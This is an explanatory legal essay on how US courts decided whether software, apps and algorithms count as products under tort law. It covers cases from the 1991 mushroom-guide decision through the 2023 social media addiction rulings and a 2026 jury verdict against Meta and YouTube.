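# How US Courts Treated Software and Algorithms as Products Before Generative AI

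## Products, services and information in liability law

American product liability law, a branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries that their defective products cause. Courts developed it during the twentieth century in cases about goods such as soda bottles, cars and power tools, and they mostly excluded services and information. Software is hard to classify because companies distribute identical copies to millions of people, as they do with mass-produced goods, but it is intangible and much of what it delivers is words and pictures. Courts therefore often have to decide whether an app is a product before they can consider whether it was defective.

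Plaintiffs usually want courts to treat software as a product because a seller can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the maker owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and injured her as a result. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article arguing for product liability over social media, explains why courts came to find negligence law inadequate. Mass manufacturing separated buyers from the people who made their goods. Warranty law generally required a contract between the two, and a negligence suit required finding unreasonable conduct somewhere in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed strict liability in a 1944 concurrence about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, and wrote it into California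 law for a majority in 1963. He reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries because they could foresee hazards and insure against them, while the public couldn't.

Strict liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Since every copy of a program is normally the same, the claims that matter most for software are design defect and failure to warn. A design defect is a flaw in how a product was planned, so it is present in every copy. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. California has two tests for a design defect. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether the benefits of the design outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer design.

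The second test comes fairly close to asking what a sensible designer would have done, and the words "should have known" make the warning claim depend partly on whether the company was careless. Strict liability therefore differs less from negligence than the names suggest. It still helps plaintiffs a lot, because they don't have to identify a particular bad decision inside the company or establish a duty of care. Both of the main media cases discussed below failed because the plaintiffs couldn't establish that duty.

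### State definitions and section 19

Product liability is a matter of state law, so there is no national definition of "product". Ohio's statute covers only tangible things, which ended the Ohio claims in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, a November 2023 ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded the point. Arkansas also requires a "tangible object", according to a fifty-state survey by Bexis, a defense-side lawyer who blogs under that pen name. Arizona's definition is circular, since it defines a product as the product, or any component of it, that the lawsuit is about. Georgia's strict liability statute doesn't define the term, and New York has no strict liability statute and relies instead on a line of cases that its highest court began in 1973.

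New Jersey's act imposes strict liability for defective products and also does not define "product." The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) recounts how the federal appeals court in *Rodgers v. Christie*, a suit over a risk-scoring tool, took a definition from the Third Restatement. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements to summarize what courts have decided. Courts may follow them but need not. Federal judges rely on them when state law is unsettled because they have to predict what the state's highest court would do. State courts can later decide that the prediction was wrong.

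The Second Restatement, from 1965, imposed strict liability on sellers of defective products without saying what a product was. It gave examples, among them a tire, a gas stove, a chair and an insecticide. The Third Restatement, from 1998, added a definition in section 19, which has these parts:

- The core of the definition is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption".
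- Something else, for example electricity or real estate, also counts if the setting in which people distribute and use it is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible personal property.
- Services are not products, even when a company provides them commercially.
- Human blood and tissue fall outside the rules altogether.

Under the second part, most courts treat electricity as a product once it passes through the customer's meter and enters the building. The exclusion of services covers medical and legal help, as well as the installation or repair of a product. According to SCOCAblog, the traditional reason for the exclusion is that a provider usually deals directly with the customer and shapes the work to that person's needs, which makes negligence easier to prove and weakens the case for strict liability.

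The section 19 drafters took no position on whether software is a product. They noted that scholars had long urged courts to treat it as one, and that courts could look to sales law for guidance. Bexis reads the section as limiting products to physical things, while SCOCAblog reads it as allowing software to qualify. The section can cover electricity, which is not a physical object, and this counts against the strict version of Bexis's reading. But a plaintiff must still show convincingly that an intangible item resembles physical goods in both distribution and use, and it isn't enough that the company's marketing calls the item a product.

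### The mushroom guide

Under the information exception, product liability does not cover harm caused by the information in a tangible object, because ideas and expression are not products even when the object that carries them is. Courts cite the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) for this exception. In that case, the court applied California law to a book about mushrooms.

*The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was a reference guide to finding, collecting and cooking mushrooms. Two British authors wrote it and a British company first published it. Putnam, an American publisher, bought finished copies and distributed them in the United States, but did not write or edit the text. In 1988 two readers used the book's descriptions to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill after eating what they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. They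 sued Putnam under several theories, including strict product liability, negligence and misrepresentation, alleging that the book gave misleading information about how to identify the deadliest species. The trial judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the appeals court agreed.

Judge Joseph Sneed used a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets to distinguish a book's paper and print from its ideas and expression. He wrote that only the paper and print can be a product, and that other bodies of law, such as copyright, libel and negligence, deal with the ideas and expression. In support, he cited the Second Restatement's examples of products, all of them physical, and the purposes of strict liability. Under that doctrine, a seller is liable even after taking "all possible care". Society accepts this for manufactured goods, even though it may discourage some innovation, because it spreads the costs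 of accidents.

Sneed thought liability without fault should not extend to words, because the threat of it could inhibit people from sharing "thoughts and theories". He borrowed a New York court's question about whether anyone would dare to write on how to cut trees or keep bees. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule, covering only books that instruct readers in dangerous physical activities. The court rejected this rule because it saw no stable way to separate a book on how to exercise from one on how to live a good life, since ideas are so often tied to some proposed action.

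The negligence claim failed for a different reason. The court held that a publisher has no duty of care to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes, though it can take one on. (*Good Housekeeping* magazine had done so in an earlier case by examining a product and giving it a seal of approval.) The court also cited the First Amendment as a reason not to create such a duty. The plaintiffs argued that Putnam should at least have warned readers that the book was incomplete or unchecked. The court answered that Putnam could not know what to warn about without doing the investigation it had no duty to do, and that a publisher that does not guarantee a book's accuracy need not say so.

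The strict liability holding rests on the nature of a book's contents, so it would presumably protect an author as well as a publisher. The negligence holding depends heavily on Putnam's role as a distributor of other people's text, so a company that writes its own material or code can't rely on it as easily.

### Charts, compasses and a remark about software

The *Winter* plaintiffs' best argument was that courts had already treated one kind of printed information, aeronautical charts, as a product. Federal and California courts had applied product liability to these charts in at least four cases between 1981 and 1985. In one, *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, the chart failed to show the highest land near a landing site. The trial judge had thought strict liability applied only to innately dangerous items, such as explosives. The California Court of Appeal reversed, observing that it would be hard to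 imagine a commodity with more lethal potential than a navigation aid with that omission. The plaintiffs argued that a mushroom guide is much the same because it depicts natural features and people rely on it while doing something hazardous.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It called aeronautical charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass. It read *Fluor* as establishing only that a product can injure someone without physically striking them. A compass, for example, can injure its user by exploding in their hand or by malfunctioning and leading them over a cliff. The court considered the mushroom guide more like a book on how to use a compass, and therefore "pure thought and expression".

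The distinction between charts and guidebooks is the weakest part of the opinion. The charts were dangerous because their information was wrong, not because of the paper they were printed on. Section 19's drafters seem to have noticed the problem, since they suggested that the better view would treat a false chart as a misrepresentation. The Northern District of California later offered another explanation, that an error in a chart is unambiguous and so resembles a classic product defect. But any expert can also check whether a guide describes a poisonous species incorrectly. A more workable distinction may be how people use each one. A pilot flying in cloud follows the chart's figures directly, as she would an instrument's, while a guide's reader has to interpret a description and match it to what is growing in front of him. That is a difference of degree, and plenty of software falls somewhere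 between the two.

Just after the compass comparison, Sneed added that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" may be another good analogy to a chart. Plaintiffs have relied on that sentence ever since, but it carries little authority. The case did not involve software, Sneed wrote only "may", and the remark is dicta, meaning a comment that the court did not need for its decision and that binds nobody. The sentence also describes only programs that malfunction, say by miscalculating a dose, and not programs that injure someone while doing exactly what their designers intended.

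### Games, films and websites

Eleven years later, another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, applied the information exception to digital media in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). On December 1, 1997, Michael Carneal, a 14-year-old student, shot and killed three girls and wounded five other students at Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky. Investigators found that he regularly played shooting games such as *Doom* and *Quake*, owned a tape of the film *The Basketball Diaries*, and had visited pornographic websites. The girls' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and the websites, arguing that the violent content was a product defect.

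To meet the objection about tangibility, the parents argued that game cartridges and cassettes are physical objects. They argued that the websites qualified too, because internet transmissions are electrical pulses and a court applying Kentucky law had already held that electricity was a product. The court agreed in part, saying that if a video cassette exploded and hurt someone, it would be a product and its maker would be strictly liable. But the parents' theory was that words and images had led Carneal to kill, and the court, citing *Winter*, distinguished the containers from what they communicated. It had done nearly the same in 1990, in a suit that blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for a boy's suicide.

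Under this approach, whether a cartridge is a product depends on what the plaintiff says went wrong with it. This matters for software because a program usually does more than communicate. While discussing free speech, the Sixth Circuit observed that some features of a video game, such as how the player controls it, are "not terribly communicative". The parents had not complained about any of these features, so the court had no reason to decide whether such a feature could be a product.

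Whether the games were products also affected what the parents had to prove. Their negligence claim failed because the court thought the killings too unforeseeable for the companies to owe the victims a duty of care. The court acknowledged that this failure would have been irrelevant if the games had been products. The parents would then have needed to establish only causation, though the court expected them to struggle with that too.

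### Software as goods and as machine parts

By then, courts had been treating software as a good in commercial law for years. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute for commercial deals that states have adopted with variations. Its sales chapter applies to "goods", broadly things that are movable at the time of sale. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a software system for medical laboratories was a good under California's version. In *Neilson Business Equipment Center v. Monteleone* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a turnkey computer system leased to a doctor's practice was also a good, treating the hardware, software and services as one package. Courts usually treat mass-market software as a good and software written for a single customer as a service.

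Classifying software as a good doesn't necessarily make it a product in liability law. The cases that did so were contract disputes, in which a dissatisfied customer wanted compensation for a system that didn't work as promised. Classifying the deal as a sale of goods determined which warranties applied between the two parties. Strict product liability protects people from injury whether or not they had a contract with the maker, so a court can sensibly treat software as a good in a warranty dispute without treating it as a product in an injury case. The cases are also old, and software in the 1980s often came with hardware, for a known customer, which further weakens the analogy. Bexis adds that later revisions to the code's model text have moved away from treating software as a good, defining it as "information" instead. The Northern District of California rejected the analogy in 2023 but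 allowed that someone might yet produce a workable version of it.

The stronger precedent is a case about code inside a machine, because someone died. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a Michigan plant where robots welded trailer hitches for Ford pickups. The computer that controlled the line was programmed so that opening a door to one zone shut down only that zone. In July 2015 she climbed over a lowered wall from a stopped zone into a live one, apparently to free a jammed robot arm. Another robot then brought in a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would stop all of it.

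In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), a federal trial court in the Western District of Michigan held that the programming was a product. The defendants wanted that result because Michigan's product liability statute caps damages and displaces ordinary negligence claims. For the same reason, Holbrook's husband argued that the code was not a product, relying on section 19. The judge declined to follow section 19 because she found no Michigan case that used its definition. She reasoned that the state's statute counts "any and all component parts" as products, and that the robots would not have moved without the code. Alternatively, she reasoned, the code was part of the line's design. The husband lost his negligence claim, and Flex-N-Gate, the company that had ordered the line, left the case because it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute. The product claims against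 Prodomax, which had built the line, continued.

Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) told clients that the decision might be an outlier, since courts had largely found that software was not a product. Eric Alexander, a defense lawyer writing on the same blog as Bexis, worried that the label could bring strict liability to "everything software does". His worry seems to overread the case. Michigan allows negligence as one theory within a product liability action, so calling the code a product did not by itself excuse the family from proving carelessness. The judge also said that the code might be a product in its own right, but her stronger reason was that it was part of an assembly line, which plainly was a product.

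A phone app or website is not a component of anything its maker sells, and the person it injures is usually not suing for breach of a sales contract. So in most states the plaintiff must argue that the software is "sufficiently analogous" to a physical product, while the defendant will call it a service or a source of information. The plaintiff's argument had a poor record before chatbots arrived. In 2022 the legal scholar Michael Rustad, whom Bexis counts among those who want liability to expand, wrote that no reported case had held a software manufacturer strictly liable for defects in its software.

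## Why some courts held that software was not a product

Before chatbots, courts that refused to treat software as a product usually reasoned that it was information, that it was a service, or that it was intangible and behaved differently for each user. Most of these rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. The best-known exception is *Rodgers v. Christie*, a 2020 decision by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a formula that helped judges decide which defendants to release before trial.

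### Software as information

On April 5, 2017, police arrested Jules Black, of Vineland, New Jersey, for illegally possessing a gun. A judge released him the next day. Three days later, Black allegedly drove up to Christian Rodgers, who was running an errand, and shot him dead from the car. Black pleaded not guilty to murder. Rodgers's mother, June, later blamed the scoring tool the court had used, according to WHYY's *Mother of slain N.J. man blames computer program for his shooting*.

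The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and New Jersey adopted it when the state largely gave up cash bail at the start of 2017. The formula uses facts such as a defendant's age, current charges, past convictions and missed court dates to produce two scores from one to six. One estimates the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime, and the other the risk that he will not return to court. In New Jersey, a second program converts the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant, release him with conditions, or detain him. The judge decides, but state law allows detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. In Black's case, the system recommended weekly reporting to court staff, and the prosecutor did not seek detention. After the killing, WHYY reports, the state judiciary changed the system to recommend detention for anyone facing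 serious gun charges.

June Rodgers sued the foundation under New Jersey's Products Liability Act. Judge Joseph Rodriguez dismissed the case in June 2019 because he did not consider the assessment a product. He also wrote that it "merely informs a judge's decision" and does not replace it (Arnold Ventures, *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed*, 2019). As an alternative ground, he held that the complaint did not plausibly allege proximate causation, meaning a close enough link between the tool and the death.

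The Third Circuit affirmed in March 2020. Both sides accepted the definition of a product in section 19 of the Third Restatement, and the court held that the assessment did not meet it for two reasons. First, the foundation had not distributed the tool commercially, and Rodgers forfeited any challenge on this point by not raising it on appeal. Second, the tool was neither tangible property nor "remotely" analogous to it. Her own complaint called it an "algorithm" or "formula", and the court agreed with Rodriguez that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. The court reasoned that they fall outside the definition and that imposing strict liability for spreading ideas would raise First Amendment problems, much the same concern as in *Winter*.

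Rodgers answered only that the tool's defects made New Jersey's release system unfit for its purpose. The court replied that the act covers defective products, not everything that causes harm or fails to work. It did not reach the causation ruling. Causation would have been a serious obstacle anyway, because after the tool produced its scores, a prosecutor did not seek detention, a judge made the release decision, and the gunman committed the shooting.

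Although *Rodgers* is an appellate decision, it is non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts, and it applies only New Jersey law. It was also a poor test of the product question, because Rodgers's lawyers barely argued it. They told the court that the "sole issue" was whether Rodriguez had wrongly felt bound by an earlier constitutional case about the release system. The opinion is short and doesn't discuss the aeronautical chart cases.

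In 2020, Fierro, Segura and Tabibkhoei, defense lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, still predicted that courts would follow *Rodgers* and find that artificial intelligence is not a product. They thought the First Amendment reasoning could extend to medical software, because a program that suggests a diagnosis offers an idea for a person to act on. This seems right for software that only advises, but it would not cover an insulin pump that changes the dose itself, because no one considers the change before the pump makes it.

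Three years later, the companies in the federal social media litigation cited *Rodgers* as a reason to dismiss the whole case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished it on two grounds. First, the foundation's tool, unlike social media platforms, was not commercially available. Second, the claims about recommendation algorithms were already out of her case because of Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supply. Neither ground required her to disagree with the Third Circuit. The second leaves open the hard question in *Rodgers*, which is whether an algorithm's recommendations could be a product if Section 230 did not apply.

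If a company had licensed the same formula to New Jersey for an annual fee, it could not have pointed to a lack of commercial distribution. A fee may not be necessary, since Gonzalez Rogers counted free platforms funded by advertising as commercially available. But if the plaintiff had argued that the formula gave too little weight to gun charges, she would still have been challenging a recommendation, and she would still have lost under *Rodgers*. She would have had a better case if the program had lost one of Black's convictions while loading his record, because she could then have argued that the software malfunctioned. That argument is closer to the wrong chart and to the remark about software in *Winter*.

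A California appeals court left room for a claim like that in *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). Software that pharmacies used to print drug information had shortened the manufacturer's warnings and left out the most serious one. A patient who took the drug went blind and argued that the defective product was the program, not the information it produced. The court declined to reject this theory at that early stage, largely because the software company had not argued against it. As the Northern District of California noted, the court did not hold that the program was a product. But the case shows how a plaintiff can answer the objection that information is not a product when the fault lies in how a program processes accurate text.

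### Software as a service

Section 19 excludes services, and in 2022 and 2023 several trial courts used that category to dispose of product claims against software companies:

- In *Jackson v. Airbnb* (2022), a 17-year-old staying at an Airbnb property shot and killed someone with a gun from a Snapchat sale. The victim's mother sued Airbnb, and a federal court in California held that the platform was more like a service than a product.
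- In *Quinteros v. InnoGames* (2022), a federal court in Washington State called the online game *Forge of Empires* "software as a service", at least as the plaintiff had described it.
- In *Burghart v. South Correctional Entities* (2023), the same federal court applied that label to software that a jail used to monitor prisoners' health.
- In *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), a federal court in California held that Snapchat was more like a service.
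- In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state court reached the same conclusion about Facebook because it connects its users with one another.

Gonzalez Rogers reviewed these cases and found that they offered "minimal, if any, rationale". She supposed that the judges had found the answer obvious or that nobody had contested it. SCOCAblog likewise observes that the *Ziencik* court decided the point with little discussion. The five rulings are also not fully independent, since *Jacobs* relied on *Jackson* and *Burghart* relied on *Quinteros*.

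The reasoning in the two Washington cases relies too heavily on the phrase "software as a service". This is the industry's name for programs that customers use over the internet instead of installing their own copy. It describes how software is delivered and doesn't settle which legal category it belongs to. The judge in *Jacobs* refused to treat Facebook as a product merely because the company called it one, and courts should be equally cautious about the word "service".

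The argument is stronger when the software is only the means of obtaining something that people do for the customer. The Uber app is the clearest example, and courts have disagreed about it. Two California trial judges, in 2020 and 2022, held that it was not a product because its dominant purpose was to provide transportation. One of them noted that the plaintiffs themselves said they had used the app to get a ride. In 2024 a federal court handling passengers' sexual assault claims applied California law and held that the app was a product. According to SCOCAblog, the court reasoned that Uber designs and distributes the interface, and that people use it much as they would a physical appliance.

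The California judges focused on what the customer wanted, while the federal court focused on what Uber had made. SCOCAblog prefers the federal approach, and would treat the app as the product and the ride as the service. I think that division is more useful, though it doesn't help every passenger. A complaint only that a driver behaved badly concerns the ride, however the app is classified. A product claim requires some feature of the app's design that contributed to the injury. The dispute matters less for social media because those platforms don't exist to supply a separate service such as a ride, as Gonzalez Rogers noted when the companies raised the Uber litigation.

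### Software that changes with the user

On October 13, 2023, a month before the federal social media ruling, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court made the most developed argument against treating software as a product. She oversaw the parallel state cases, in which minors and their parents were suing the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs alleged that endless feeds, "likes", badly timed notifications, photo filters and weak age checks had addicted children and led to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. The companies filed a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. At this pleading stage, a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they state a legal claim.

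Kuhl's ruling rested on more than the intangibility of platforms, which SCOCAblog's summary treats as decisive. She did say that platforms are intangible, but section 19 allows for intangible products, so she also asked whether social media presents the problems that product liability was meant to solve. She thought it did not. Social media users deal directly with the company, unlike the buyers whom the doctrine was meant to help. And on the plaintiffs' account, the companies already knew of the dangers, which Kuhl called "features" and not "bugs", because they had built them in to keep children online.

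Kuhl also thought that the platforms lacked the uniformity of ordinary goods. She accepted the allegation that every user gets the same underlying algorithm, but reasoned that no two users have the same experience because the algorithm adapts what it delivers to each of them. By contrast, an aeronautical chart misleads every pilot in the same way, and electricity reaches every house in much the same form. The plaintiffs argued that strict liability would make their claims easier to prove, encourage safer design and spread the cost of injuries. Kuhl answered that if those benefits were enough, almost any tort could become a product liability claim, even without a product.

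Her next objection was that California's two tests for a design defect, consumer expectations and risk versus benefit, both assume a fixed thing with a known function. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass without cutting their feet. On a social media site, a grandmother may want only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants customers and a teenager wants comments on her photos. Kuhl saw no single function that a jury could measure the design against. She thought the case was about how the companies behaved toward their users over time, and wrote that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

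SCOCAblog replies that this confuses the product with its output. A hammer is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and the feed's code is the same for everyone even though the videos differ. That answers part of the objection, but a hammer doesn't adapt to its owner's behavior, which was Kuhl's point. A hearing aid that adjusts to its wearer would be a better comparison, and no one doubts that it is a product. Some of the challenged features hardly adapt, such as an age check that accepts any birth date a child enters. Kuhl's argument from varied expectations also seems too broad, since people use phones and kitchen knives for many purposes and still expect them to be reasonably safe.

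Her argument about the purpose of the doctrine is harder to answer. If the companies knew what they were doing, the plaintiffs can try to prove negligence and have less need for strict liability. But the fact that one group of plaintiffs can manage without strict liability doesn't explain why the thing that injured them is not a product. Car makers also sometimes know that a design is dangerous, and their cars are still products.

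Kuhl dismissed all four product claims, including two that alleged negligent design and negligent failure to warn. She allowed an ordinary negligence claim and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks. Under California's Civil Code, everyone has a duty to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, and courts should create exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. She drew on a 2023 appellate decision holding that a scooter rental company owed a duty of care when it put its scooters out for public use. The defendant therefore owed the plaintiffs a duty, unlike the defendant in *Winter*, which owed its readers none. Section 230 and the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claim, because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the design of the platforms, and not just other people's posts, had injured them.

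### A "false dichotomy"

Another judge of the same court took a different view in *Neville v. Snap* (2024). The plaintiffs alleged that Snapchat had become an open-air drug market and that its design had foreseeably led to the deaths of minors who bought fentanyl from other users. They brought the same four kinds of product claim that Kuhl had dismissed, and Snap replied that Snapchat was a service. As SCOCAblog recounts, the judge called the choice between a tangible product and a service a "false dichotomy", because neither category describes Snapchat adequately. The Restatement's drafters wrote their definition "long before the applicable technology existed". The judge thought whether Snapchat was a product should depend more on the policies behind product liability than on a fixed definition, and declined to decide the question on a demurrer.

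*Neville* is a good reply to courts that assumed software must be a service because it wasn't a physical object. It does less to show that Snapchat is a product. The judge left that question open until there was more evidence, but in California whether something is a product is a question of law for the judge, so more evidence won't necessarily answer it. Evidence could still help by showing how a feature works and whether it differs from one user to the next. For now, two judges in one courthouse have given different answers on similar claims, and neither answer binds the other judge or any other court.

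### A verdict without a product

In the first state case to reach a jury, the plaintiff won at trial without a strict liability claim. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury did not consider strict liability because Kuhl's 2023 ruling had removed it from the case.

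Kuhl had left open in 2023 whether a plaintiff could claim negligent failure to warn outside product liability. Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s suit alleged that the companies had breached their duty by failing to warn of the risks. Negligence therefore covered much of what the product claims would have covered, but her lawyers had to prove carelessness. They could do this in a case about features that the companies had deliberately built and studied. It would be much harder for someone injured by a flaw that the maker had no reason to suspect, so the loss of strict liability would matter most in such cases.

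The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9, 2026. In a 26-page ruling, she found "substantial evidence" that the companies had caused the plaintiff's harms, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also upheld the punitive damages and again rejected the defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

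More trials have followed. One against Meta opened in federal court on August 18, according to ABC News' *Opening statements in Meta's latest social media addiction trial begin* (2026). Jury selection in the second Los Angeles test case, against Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*. The K.G.M. appeal could produce the first appellate ruling on whether these companies owe young users a duty of care. It may well not decide whether a platform is a product, because Meta and YouTube won that point in 2023 and have no reason to raise it.

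## The 2023 federal ruling that judged social media features one by one

On November 14, 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California let much of a social media case go forward as a product liability suit. A month earlier, in a similar case in California state court, Judge Kuhl had ruled that social media platforms are not products. Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered whether each feature the plaintiffs complained about could support a product claim. She did not decide whether each platform as a whole was a product.

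Her case combined hundreds of suits on behalf of children and adolescents against the same companies. The joint complaint ran to nearly 300 pages and made eighteen claims, so she had the plaintiffs choose five to argue first. Four were product claims: strict liability for design defects and for failure to warn under New York law, and negligence on the same two grounds under Georgia law. Like Kuhl, she ruled at the pleading stage.

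### Earlier rulings on app design

Gonzalez Rogers relied on three earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed an app's design for an injury. The most authoritative was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her. Snapchat had a "speed filter" that let users display their speed on a photo or video. The parents who sued alleged that many users believed Snap would reward them for showing more than 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this. Their children died when the car they were in left the road at over 100 miles per hour while one of them had the filter open.

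The trial judge in *Lemmon* had ruled that Section 230 barred the suit. The Ninth Circuit reversed because Snap had made the speed filter and could have removed it without altering anything that users posted. But the court only assumed that the filter was a product. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the judges may have found this obvious. The Georgia Supreme Court made the same assumption in another speed filter case, *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). *Lemmon* is therefore much better authority on Section 230 than on what counts as a product.

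In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court held, on a full record of evidence, that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver whose car caused the injury. The court reasoned that Lyft had designed and distributed the app, and that the alleged defect was the way the app got drivers into the habit of constantly checking it. Gonzalez Rogers considered *Brookes* the closest case to her own. She described the court as an intermediate appellate court, but it was a circuit court, which in Florida is a trial court, so the decision has less weight than her description implies.

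In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a federal trial court in Oregon considered a lawsuit against Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random for video chats. The site had paired a girl with a man who then abused her. Omegle argued that she was suing over what the man had communicated. The court disagreed, because the site had made the match before either of them said anything and could have avoided the danger by not matching children with adults.

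### Why neither side won outright

The companies argued that their platforms were services, that the whole case concerned content, and that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred every claim. The plaintiffs argued that the platforms were products and that neither law barred any of the claims. Gonzalez Rogers called both approaches "overly simplistic and misguided". She thought earlier courts had reached different answers because each had looked at a particular function and the harm it caused.

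The plaintiffs first argued that the platforms were tangible because the apps make noises and vibrate, and because the companies track physical behavior, such as how long a child's finger hovers over an image. The judge answered that the phone vibrates, not the app. If the vibration made an app tangible, there would be no difference between a phone maker and a company whose software runs on the phone.

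The plaintiffs also compared downloading an app from an app store to buying a container from the Container Store. The judge rejected the comparison because people can also reach the platforms through websites and YouTube comes preinstalled on many smart televisions. This reasoning is weak, since companies sell ordinary goods through several channels too, and a radio that comes with a car is still a product. But the plaintiffs had devoted only two paragraphs to the whole analogy to tangible property. The judge also rejected their analogy to sales law.

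Gonzalez Rogers also rejected the companies' claim that all the complaints were about content. They had argued that even the complaints about deleting an account were an attempt to restrict what minors could see. She pointed out that a child may want to leave Facebook for reasons unrelated to what it publishes.

### What Section 230 removed

Section 230 does not protect a company merely because someone else's post played a part in an injury. Under Ninth Circuit law, the question is whether the duty that the plaintiff wants to enforce comes from the company's role as a publisher of that post. Gonzalez Rogers therefore asked whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing what it published from its users, or how. For these features she thought it could not, and she dismissed the design claims about them:

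- endless feeds and videos that play automatically
- algorithms that select posts to keep users engaged
- suggestions that connect minors with adult strangers
- notifications about other people's posts, comments and likes
- default limits on how long or how often someone can use the app, and blocks at night or during school hours
- short or disappearing posts, and private messages
- the publication of minors' locations

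The plaintiffs' main argument about algorithms was that the companies were not really choosing content. They said TikTok's system depended more on how long a user watched a video than on its subject, so its purpose was to capture attention. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the purpose made no difference, because a company that decides which posts to show, and to whom, is publishing them. If wanting to hold people's attention removed the protection, any website that made money by interesting its users would lose it.

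Some of Gonzalez Rogers's distinctions are narrow. A claim about tools that let teenagers limit their own screen time survived, while a claim about limits that the company imposes by default did not, because default limits would force the company to publish less. Both kinds of limit reduce the number of posts teenagers see, but they differ in who chooses the limit. She also distinguished *Omegle* from the claims about suggestions that introduce children to adults, because Omegle's users had not yet created any conversation when the site paired them, whereas Facebook and Snapchat recommend existing profiles. But the danger in both cases was the introduction, so a court could reasonably have treated them alike.

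Section 230 did not bar failure-to-warn claims about any of the features, including those on the list, because a company can warn parents that its algorithm may be addictive without changing what the algorithm shows. The companies had barely argued otherwise. It is unclear how much this helps the plaintiffs, because the judge later limited the companies' duties as product makers to the features she found to be products.

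### What the First Amendment removed

The First Amendment barred one more design claim, about the timing and clustering of notifications that promote a company's own content. Snap, for example, sends trophies and other awards to frequent users. Section 230 did not protect these messages, since Snap wrote them. But they were speech, and Gonzalez Rogers saw no way to correct their frequency without changing when and how much the company spoke.

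The judge did not extend this protection to filters that alter a user's appearance. The companies cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit had protected a magazine's digitally altered film stills. She answered that the court had protected the pictures, not the editing software, and that the companies did not claim to express anything through their filters. They also did not argue in time that labels or warnings would force them to speak, so she did not decide that question.

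### The product test

For the definition of a product, Gonzalez Rogers turned to section 19 of the Third Restatement. She had two main questions about each remaining feature. One was whether it resembled tangible property. The other was whether the complaint was content-agnostic, meaning that the alleged defect did not depend on what the words, images or videos said. She allowed that one question might be enough for some features. All of these passed:

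| Feature | Alleged defect | Her reason for treating it as a product |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | A child whom the site rejects can enter an earlier birth date and join | Comparable to child locks on physical goods; concerns how children get access |
| Parental controls and notifications | Parents have few ways to learn of or limit a child's use | Comparable to locks on medicine bottles and televisions |
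| Screen-time limits | Users lack adequate ways to limit their sessions | Comparable to timers, alarms and the limits built into phones; concerns time spent, whatever the user watches |
| Account deletion | Leaving Facebook or Instagram takes about seven buttons and a 30-day wait | Unrelated to ideas; users do it themselves, without the staff help typical of a service |
| Labels on edited images | Users cannot tell which pictures someone has altered | A label helps people interpret a photo without changing it; she called this "a closer question" |
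| Filters | They promote unrealistic standards of beauty or, in one case, fast driving | The tool is separate from the pictures people make with it; *Lemmon* covered the speed filter |
| Reporting of child abuse material | People must log in before they can report it | A matter of interface and system design |

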